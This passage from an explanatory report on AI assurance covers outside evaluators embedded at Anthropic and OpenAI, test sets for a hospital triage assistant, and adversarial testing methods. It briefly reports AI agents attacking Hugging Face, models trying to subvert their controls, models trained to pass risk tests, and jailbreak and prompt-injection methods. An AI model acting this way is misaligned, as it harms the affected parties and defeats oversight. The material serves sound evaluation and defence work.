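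It is especially hard for assessors to be independent and also have access to the data they need. Kim and colleagues want people outside the team that designs, builds and runs a system to do the assurance, because insiders may have a conflict of interest. But they acknowledge that outside auditors may lack critical data. Their own third-party method has had only an early trial on two tools, one for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, along with six interviews with experts.

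### What outside evaluators can see

In autumn 2026 two leading AI developers tried to get both by bringing outside evaluators into their offices. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is a good one, because a model can do damage inside the company while its developers are still working on it.

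In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. The company can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

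*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December because the material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

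An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms but a more open result. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing. Two reports on different subjects can't establish that deeper evaluations are harder for readers to check, but there is good reason to expect this, because more of the evidence in a deeper evaluation is confidential.

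OpenAI announced its own scheme in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a set task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

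Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

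In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

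Apollo's pilot looks close to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, because it involved months of work, interviews, and a view of training data and monitoring. Von Arx's complaint is that it lacked internal messages and a free choice of whom to interview, which belong to AAL-3. So the critics are right that Apollo saw less than an employee does, but it saw much more than most outside testers had before.

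An evaluator can have access without being independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Those terms give Anthropic no veto, which answers part of the complaint, because METR can now publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. But the arrangement is still voluntary, so Anthropic could end METR's access if it were willing to accept the bad publicity, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

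The hospital can adopt the best of these terms at almost no cost. Its contract with the supplier should let the outside testers report every failure they find and list anything they asked to see but weren't given.

### Whether levels deliver reliability

The case for matching testing to risk is that testers' time is limited. Suppose the hospital has 20 AI systems and 100 days of testers' time a year. An equal split gives each system five days, which is too little for the message sorter and more than a staff rota tool needs. If the other 19 systems get one day each, the sorter gets 81. Critics of levels seldom dispute this argument, and they have no obvious alternative.

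Their stronger objection is that levels prescribe activities without evidence that those activities produce the reliability the label implies. A SIL 3 label on a piece of software usually records that its developers followed the recommended techniques. IEC 61508 contains no measurements showing that software built this way has a dangerous failure less than once in 10 million hours. For aircraft, DO-178C itself states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate and that safety analysts can't use it as one.

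Aircraft software has a good record, and the discipline of DO-178C is probably one reason. But the record also includes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Engineers can follow every rule for a level and still do too little if the level was set too low.

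The objection is more serious for AI, because the activities themselves are less settled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature for the risk that people lose control of powerful AI. There is no settled way to measure that risk, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the tests meant to detect it. An auditor with perfect access could then confirm that a company ran its tests properly and still not know whether the model was safe.

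The hospital is in a better position because its patients send 2,000 urgent messages a year, nurses can usually agree on which ones are urgent, and it can count each miss. It can therefore attach a measured limit to the level and use the activities to make the measurement trustworthy. This answers most of the critics' objection when a failure is common enough to count.

Testing can't rule out the gravest and rarest harms. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which is roughly 114,000 years, and nobody can run a test that long. Engineers instead design the aircraft so that no single failure should bring it down. Critics who want the same approach for AI conclude that people should limit what a system can do, whatever its test results.

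I think they are right, and the hospital example shows that this can sometimes be easy. The hospital could let the assistant move messages up the queue but never down, while staff read everything else as quickly as before. A missed emergency would then wait little longer than it would without the assistant. The hospital could also start with one clinic that receives 5% of the messages, or about 100 urgent ones a year. If the assistant missed one in 20, ten times the limit, it would miss five a year at that clinic, compared with 100 if the whole hospital used it.

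### Requirements for the two running examples

The company can test its meeting tool in a few days by asking an employee who attended the meetings to check the summaries. It doesn't need a confidence bound or an outside tester unless managers start using the summaries to judge staff, which would change the tool's risk class.

The hospital counts misses in the assistant's own output, before the nurse reviews it. Otherwise, a good nurse's corrections could hide the assistant's misses until the nurse was absent.

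| Requirement | Meeting summariser (class 1) | Message sorter (class 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure limit | About one summary in 20 records a decision wrongly | At most one urgent message in 200 marked routine, or 10 a year, with 95% confidence |
| Cases | 60 past meetings | About 600 urgent messages if the assistant misses none, and more if it misses any, plus a separate set of edge cases |
| Attack testing | An afternoon of awkward inputs, such as people talking over each other | Several weeks, by clinicians and by specialists in attacking language models |
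| Testers | Employees who attended the meetings | People whom the supplier neither employs nor pays, with nurses as graders |
| Access | The finished product | The exact version in use, with its instructions, filters, logs and earlier test results |
| Repetition | When the supplier releases a new version | After every change to any part of the system, and on a fixed schedule between changes |
| Limits on exposure | None beyond the stated use | One clinic at first; the assistant may move messages up the queue but never down |

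## Building a set of edge cases

The hospital's test plan includes about 600 urgent messages and a separate set of edge cases. The urgent messages come from the hospital's records, so most describe common emergencies in ordinary words, and the sample may miss rare but dangerous cases. For example, if one urgent message in 1,000 comes from a chemotherapy patient with a fever, the hospital receives two such messages a year, and a random sample of 600 has only a 45% chance of including at least one. Testers therefore have to look for these cases or write them.

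*Statement 28* of Australia's government AI standard requires agencies to test reliability by "simulating edge cases", but doesn't explain where to get them. The UK's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* suggests a checklist of scenarios with the number of examples of each, plus synthetic data for scenarios that are rare but critical. Researchers have worked out much of the rest of the method since 2019, at first using photographs and short sentences.

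### Four early test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. They damaged the photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog and compression, at five levels of severity each. For each kind of damage they calculated

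corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

where AlexNet is an older network that serves as the yardstick, and then averaged the 15 results. On a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better, a newer network called ResNet-50 scored 76.7. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), but only about 23% fewer on damaged ones. Anyone who looked only at the clean photographs would have overestimated the progress.

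ImageNet-A contains undamaged photographs that are hard for neural networks to classify. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of object, deleted every picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, limited how often the same confusion could recur, and then chose clear pictures by hand. For example, they started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies and kept 80. Another network, DenseNet-121, correctly classified about 2% of the final 7,500 pictures, while graduate students correctly classified an estimated 90%.

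DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy is good evidence that DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 share weaknesses. But that figure doesn't measure how often DenseNet-121 fails on ordinary pictures of the same objects, where such networks were usually right at least 90% of the time. The set also doesn't allow a fair comparison between ResNet-50 and other networks, because the researchers chose pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong.

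The hospital would make the same mistake if it compared one supplier's assistant with a rival using the urgent messages that the first assistant had missed. Suppose each assistant misses 2% of urgent messages, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of a year's 2,000 urgent messages, the first assistant misses 40, and the rival misses about one of those 40. The rival looks 40 times better, although the two are equally good. To compare suppliers, the hospital should choose its cases without looking at any system's answers.

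*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies ideas from software testing to language models. Its method, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is an ability the task needs, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events, and each column is one of three kinds of test: simple examples with known answers, changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and changes that should push it in a known direction. Testers fill the cells using templates. For example, they turn "I didn't love the food" into a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing being described, and a program fills the slots to produce many sentences.

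They tried the method on services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed 90% to 100% of the time. BERT, a research model, failed 85% of the time, even though it had correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with negation in its usual test set. That test set had many sentences with negation, but evidently too few of this kind.

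Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. With only six people in each group, these averages are rough, but the list seems to have made most of the difference, and it takes little effort to write one. The method also helped an expert team at Microsoft, which found many new bugs after a session of about five hours, even though it had already tested its service extensively.

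Another way to find weaknesses is to edit a test item slightly so that its right answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did this for ten existing language test sets. Models' scores fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. On a reading test called DROP, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it answered both the original and all its edited versions correctly in only 39% of cases. On a test using film reviews, people did almost as well on the edited reviews as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3%), so the edits had not simply made the task harder. On another reading test, however, people lost 6.8 points.

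For most of the ten sets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 cases would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues didn't use models to write the cases, so that the cases wouldn't reflect one model's quirks.

Newer models generally do well on these image sets. *DINOv3* (2025) lists models that classify 87% to 89% of ImageNet-A correctly, and one with an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) doubt that these results entirely reflect real robustness. Models now learn from huge collections of web images, which include blurred and compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C may partly test what they have seen before. Li and colleagues made a replacement that uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. Many models did much worse on it, but the best already matched or beat the best human observers.

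CheckList's failure rates come from models that are now obsolete, but the grid and the paired edits work just as well for new systems.

### Finding cases for the hospital

The testers can start with the list of failures that the hospital wrote when it classified the assistant. For "urgent message marked routine", they ask what kind of message could cause that failure. The message might mention the alarming symptom last, for example, or describe a mild symptom that is dangerous only because of the patient's other illness. A nurse, a doctor and a developer can do this in an afternoon, and it can uncover a serious failure before it ever happens, but only if that failure is on the list.

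The hospital's records help to fill that gap. They include patients' complaints about messages that staff overlooked, and staff reports of near misses, in which someone noticed an urgent message just in time. These cases contain combinations that nobody would think to invent, such as a question about parking followed by symptoms of a stroke. They leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, and because they mostly predate the assistant, they contain few examples of errors that only software makes. The main difficulty is privacy, since someone has to remove names and dates without removing the detail that made the message urgent. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the Microsoft team already added examples to its tests after each round of bugs that its own staff or customers found.

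Doctors and nurses can write cases about emergencies that don't look like emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it underrated 52% of emergencies overall. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A hospital that asked its doctors only for textbook emergencies would probably miss this kind of failure. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, included borderline cases and atypical ones with misleading clues among their 50.

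Experts are expensive, and they tend to write more clearly than patients do. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined five medical sources and tested 12 models on judging how urgently each case needed care. The models differed most on people's own Reddit posts, where accuracy ranged from 37% to 85%. The hospital's experts should therefore take their wording from real messages where they can, and consult the receptionists who read those messages every day.

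Once the assistant has sorted some labelled messages, the testers can look for groups of messages in which its errors cluster. Suppose it sorts 3,000 old messages and gets 150 wrong, or 5%. If 16 of those errors are among the 80 messages that relatives wrote, its error rate for relatives is 20%, and the testers should write more cases of that kind. Gardner and colleagues made such comparisons easy by labelling each edit with its type. The model on the DROP test scored 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events.

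Looking for clusters can expose a weakness that no expert suspected. But it requires thousands of labelled messages, and testers can only compare groups whose features someone has recorded. If they compare 40 groups using the usual 5% significance test, about two will look unusual by chance even if the assistant treats them all alike, so testers should check any suspicious group on fresh messages. Cases found this way also come from one system's failures, so they have the same bias as ImageNet-A when testers use them to compare suppliers.

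All these sources supply candidate cases that someone thought of or came across. Testers can also search for failures by attacking the system until it breaks, which requires different skills.

### Combining conditions

A system may cope with each difficulty separately and still fail when several occur together. Suppose every test message mentions chest pain, and the testers vary four conditions: where the pain appears, how clearly the writer describes it, who writes, and whether the message also asks for something else. With two options for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible messages. There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each pair of conditions has four combinations of options, so the testers have 24 pairs to cover. Five messages are enough:

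| Message | Position of the pain | Description | Writer | Other request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First line | Clear | Patient | None |
| 2 | First line | Vague | Relative | Repeat prescription |
| 3 | Last line | Clear | Relative | Repeat prescription |
| 4 | Last line | Vague | Patient | Repeat prescription |
| 5 | Last line | Vague | Relative | None |

This is called pairwise coverage. It saves more as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions with two options each give 1,024 possible messages, but six can cover every pair. Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need more than two conditions. None of the five messages above combines all four difficulties, so an assistant that fails only on that combination would pass. Covering every set of three conditions takes eight messages, and covering all four takes the full 16.

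In the early 2000s, researchers at NIST studied failures in several kinds of conventional software. They found that most failures needed only one condition or a combination of two to trigger them, and none needed more than six. This supports pairwise coverage, which tests every pair of conditions, as a starting point for ordinary code. But a language model doesn't follow separate branches of code, so it may not fail in the same pattern. When the harm is serious and the list of conditions is short, testers should try every combination.

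Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each of their 60 cases under 16 combinations of conditions, which produced 960 answers. In borderline cases, the tool's advice was much more likely to shift when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most shifts were towards less urgent care. Running each case under only one set of conditions would not have shown this effect.

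The same method works for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as changing a booking. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, wrote a program that generates cases from an agent's rulebook. In one, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle for a hoodie. The shop doesn't allow exchanges between different types of product, so the agent should check who the customer is and then refuse. The program builds each case in steps:

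- It extracts the rules from the policy and keeps the five most important, which gives up to 2⁵ = 32 combinations of rules to challenge.
- A language model removes combinations that contradict each other.
- The program looks for suitable customers and orders in the agent's database.
- It checks that the records exist and that the agent could actually give the right response.

Abichandani and colleagues warn that these checks don't guarantee that the program has interpreted every rule correctly. A rule outside the top five also gets no cases. Their evidence is more about training than testing. After training on successful solutions to the generated tasks, one small model's average progress on an airline test rose from 0.26 to 0.37, but that test had only ten tasks. The model seems to have learned something useful from the cases, but it's less clear how many serious failures they would reveal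 in a finished agent.

### Generating variants with a model

A language model can rewrite one message in dozens of ways, such as adding spelling mistakes, making the writer sound embarrassed, or spreading the symptoms over two messages. Generating these versions takes little effort, so most of the work is in checking them. A model asked to make an urgent message sound casual may remove the symptom that made it urgent, and the expected answer for that case would then be wrong.

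In *CARE-Bench* (2026), Hua, Na and Ayubcha used GPT-5.5 to build 500 medical cases from real consultations and patients' questions. The model drafted each case, checked the draft against its source in a second role, and revised it in a third. A doctoral student in public health screened the flagged cases, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. This division of labour is sensible, but a mistake that GPT-5.5 made and didn't flag could have got through. GPT-5.5 also read the tested models' answers and decided what advice each one contained, so the same misunderstanding could affect both a case and its grading.

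The hospital's nurses should read every variant in the final set. At one minute each, 300 variants take five hours. Models tend to imitate the messages they are shown, so generating variants helps test whether a known difficulty causes failures in other wordings, but it is a poor way to find new difficulties.

### Labelling when experts disagree

Edge cases are the cases experts are most likely to disagree on. For *AcuityBench*, five emergency doctors independently rated the urgency of each of 667 cases. They could choose one of four levels, or say that two neighbouring levels were both defensible. They disagreed substantially on 217 cases, almost a third. Their agreement score was 0.04 on those cases and 0.86 on the other 450, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

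Linzmayer and colleagues kept the 217 disputed cases as a separate set and measured accuracy only on cases with one clear answer. Asking another expert might not have settled the disputes. A doctor who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases agreed with the panel's middle rating on only six.

At the hospital, three nurses label each case without seeing each other's answers or the assistant's. If they all agree, their answer is the label. If they are split between urgent and same-day, both answers are acceptable and the assistant fails only if it chooses routine. If only some of them choose routine, a doctor finds out why. The hospital's definition of "urgent" may be unclear and need rewriting, or the message may not contain enough information.

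Accepting more than one answer can raise the score a lot. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 chose the expected level of care in 77% of its answers to respiratory cases, and either the expected level or another acceptable one in 89%. The researchers had specified the acceptable answers in advance, and the hospital should do the same.

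Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, ask the simpler question of which of two patients' messages is more urgent. Their set has 1,569 messages and more than 2,000 test pairs. Because raters only compare messages, they don't have to agree on where one category ends and the next begins. But the hospital's staff open three separate queues, so the hospital still has to set those boundaries.

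Sometimes the right response is to ask for more information. Hua and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" Even with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, the 11 models they tested asked for more information and did nothing else in only 33.5% of the answers where that was correct. The hospital's assistant can't ask questions, so the nurses count both urgent and same-day as correct, since either sends the message to someone who can ask them.

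Wrong labels matter more as systems improve. If the nurses mislabel 15 of 300 cases, a perfect assistant scores 95%, and a worse one that makes the same 15 mistakes could score higher. The nurses should recheck cases where the assistant disagrees with the label, and also a sample where it agrees. If they recheck only the disagreements, they will find only the errors that lowered the assistant's score, and every correction will raise it.

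### Twelve cases for the message sorter

| Condition tested | Right answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A patient on chemotherapy has a temperature of 38.5°C but feels well | Urgent | List of failures |
| A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks about painkillers for a headache and mentions flashing lights | Urgent | Midwife |
| A patient with type 1 diabetes is vomiting, very thirsty and breathing fast, and blames a takeaway | Urgent | Idea from Ramaswamy and colleagues |
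| A teenager has sudden pain in one testicle and thinks it is a football injury | Urgent | Idea from Cai and colleagues |
| "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" | Urgent or same-day | Hua and colleagues |
| "The chest pain I had last month hasn't come back. When is my check-up?" | Routine | Contrast pair |
| "The chest pain I had last month has come back. When is my check-up?" | Urgent | Contrast pair |
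| A son asks for his father's repeat prescription and ends with "his chest feels funny again" | Urgent | Combined conditions |
| "cant breth proply since the new tablets, sory to bother you" | Urgent | Variant written by a model and checked by a nurse |
| A question in English about parking, followed by stroke symptoms in Polish | Urgent | Complaint |
| Heavy bleeding after an operation, mentioned just after the point where the hospital's software cuts off long messages | Urgent | Near miss |
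| "This waiting list will be the death of me", with a question about an appointment date | Routine | Cluster of false alarms |

The two routine cases with alarming words catch an assistant that marks everything urgent. The long message has to go through the hospital's real software, because sending the text straight to the model would not test whether the software cuts it off.

### Keeping the set useful

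If the supplier sees all of the hospital's cases, it can make the system handle those messages correctly without fixing the underlying weaknesses. The hospital therefore divides its 300 cases at random, gives the supplier half and keeps the rest secret. If the new version passes 147 of the 150 shared cases but only 126 of the 150 secret ones, the supplier has probably just fixed how the system handles individual messages. Variants of one message must stay in the same half, or the supplier will in effect have seen some of the secret cases. Hua and colleagues also divided their test cases: 62 are public, and researchers can get the other 61 only if they agree not to distribute them. The two parts have almost the same mix of right answers, so a model that does much better on the public part may have been trained on it.

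Published cases can accidentally end up in training data, because developers collect text from the web. *AcuityBench*, for example, draws on public sources, so a hospital that borrowed its cases couldn't be sure that a model hadn't been trained on them. Testing can also leak the secret messages, because each run sends them to the supplier's computers. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping the messages or training on them, and the hospital should replace some of them every year.

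The hospital also numbers each version of the set. For every case, it records the source, each nurse's label, the reason for the final answer and the date. Medical advice changes, so a message that was routine last year may be urgent this year. If the hospital changes the cases and the assistant at the same time, it can't tell which change affected the score, so it should first run the old assistant on the new cases.

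Cases that every system passes no longer help the hospital choose between suppliers, and a set full of them makes every supplier look excellent. The hospital should replace them in its comparison set but keep them, because an update could break something that used to work. It can move them to the regression tests it repeats after every change.

### Reading the results

A supplier may report that its tests cover all 40 conditions on its list. That can be true even if the list leaves out half of what patients write about, because the people who wrote the list also decided what counted as complete. To check, the hospital can ask a nurse who didn't help write the list to match each of 200 recent messages to a condition. If 30 match nothing, those messages show what the list is missing. This check works best for common omissions and will usually miss a danger that turns up twice a year, so the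 hospital still needs its experts and its records of past incidents.

People also mistake the pass rate on hard cases for the success rate in use. If the assistant fails 30 of the 300 edge cases, that 10% failure rate doesn't mean it will miss 10% of the hospital's urgent messages. The testers could lower that rate to about 5% by adding 300 easy cases, without changing the assistant.

The mix of cases also affects the error rates in published tests. In the respiratory study, Grok 4.1 underrated the urgency in 13% of all its answers, but in 22% of its answers to high-risk cases. To estimate the rate it should expect, the hospital would need to weight the results by its operational profile.

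## Testing against deliberate attack

The hospital's 300 edge cases stay the same however the assistant handles them. An attacker whose attempt fails works out why and tries something else. Adversarial testers do the same, so their results depend on their skill, their access to the system, their time and the number of tries they get. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, held one in November 2026 in which 4,508 people attacked 26 AI models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179, about a quarter, succeeded. A supplier that picked four of these people at random as testers would have had about a 30% chance of picking nobody who had succeeded.

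Attackers also find weaknesses that nobody would think to list. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by the testing company Advai, separates failures a person could guess, such as trouble with a foggy photograph, from failures caused by small, unexpected changes. Testing edge cases mostly catches the failures people can guess, so someone usually has to search for the others.

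### The threat model

Besides who the attacker is and what they can do, a threat model should state what they want. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add that it must define success precisely, because testers who haven't agreed on what counts as a break can't count breaks. The hospital might write down three attackers:

| Attacker | Access | Aim | Success |
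|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient patient | Their own account; sees only how soon someone replies | Jump the queue | A routine message marked urgent |
| Vandal | Many stolen accounts and a program that sends messages | Bury the real emergencies | More false urgent messages in an hour than staff can read |
| Extortionist | A way into the hospital's software | Endanger patients until the hospital pays | An urgent message marked routine |

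The hospital has already decided that the assistant may move messages up the queue but never down. That rule prevents most of the harm from the extortionist's attack, as long as the extortionist can't switch it off. It doesn't stop the vandal, who wants to move messages up, so the testers should spend more time on the vandal than the hospital first expected.

They also have to decide how much to tell the attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see everything inside a model, those who see its answers and the numerical scores behind them, and those who see only the answers. The impatient patient sees even less. Security engineers still usually assume that the attacker knows the design, since staff leave and suppliers sell the same product to many customers. Testers with extra access can also find in a week what might take an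 outsider a year, but their success rate overstates what a typical patient could do.

### Counting successes

Testers use three main measures. The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that work. Success within *k* attempts is the share of goals the attacker reaches in at most *k* attempts. Effort to first success is the number of attempts, hours or dollars it takes an attacker to succeed once.

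If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, which a program might make in a few minutes. A supplier may therefore report "99% of attacks blocked" for a system that most persistent attackers would beat.

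People often compare attacks' success rates directly, even when the attacks had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack could succeed in any of up to 392 answers per goal, while the older one had a single answer. With 392 independent tries per goal, an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries would achieve about 98% of its goals.

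The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't, partly because some goals are much harder than others. Suppose testers try to make a chatbot break 100 different rules. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts per rule will break about 63 rules. If one rule always breaks and the other 99 never do, the overall success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts per rule will break only one rule.

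Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by estimating how the chance of success varies between goals. Their method predicts success within *N* attempts from a smaller test of *n* attempts:

success within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α comes from the test data and is smaller when many goals are almost impossible to reach. If attackers reach half their goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, they should reach about 80% within 1,000. If every goal were equally hard, the figure would be 99.9%. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found one attack that did worse than another on the first attempt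 but better by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can mislead a buyer.

An automated attack program can also succeed many times with only a few tricks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes researchers who used two attack programs against a small model and then retrained separate copies of the model on each program's successful attacks. When they tried new attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots, the copy trained on the first program's 7,132 attacks failed on up to 19 tasks, while the copy trained on the second program's 4,282 failed on up to 11. The researchers think the first program had mostly reworded a few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups, which is a good reason to count distinct weaknesses as well as successful attacks.

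The effort an attack takes is often the most useful measure for a buyer, who can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The institute still found a general way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

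### Small changes to images

Researchers worked out much of the theory of these attacks on image classifiers. In a well-known example from 2014, researchers at Google altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The attacker's task is an optimisation problem:

choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

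Here x is the photograph, y is its correct label, and f is the classifier. L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, δ is the change to the photograph, and ε is the most any one pixel may change. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple programs solved this problem far better than any human could, and that researchers regularly broke published defences with variants of attacks they already knew.

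Certified robustness offers a way out of this contest. For a given picture, a certificate proves that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. In one common technique, randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If the share of copies with that label is at least p, the label is safe within the distance

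R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. In a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of 0.5% in every pixel. It also covers turning one pixel from black to white, but not two. Because the program estimates p from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

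The guarantee covers one picture and one kind of change. An attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object will usually be far outside the certified distance. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, a certificate can guarantee that it will make the same mistake after small changes to the picture. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that researchers certify individual answers because no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. A classifier that gives more than one answer has to switch between answers somewhere, and a small change to a picture near that point can change its answer. The same paper reports errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers, so even a proof needs checking. In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue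 that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, partly because users expect more from the word "guaranteed" than the mathematics provides.

Certificates are even harder to apply to text. They cover tiny shifts in the numbers that represent a word, but an attacker replaces whole words. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which covers only very small language networks, reports that swapping one token (a word or part of a word) is a change about 324 times the size of the certified region. Small changes to text can also change the right answer. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" should move a message to the urgent queue, so the hospital wouldn't want a guarantee that deleting one word never changes the result.

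### Language models and agents

Attacks on language models fall into two broad groups. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents because they can send emails or make payments themselves.

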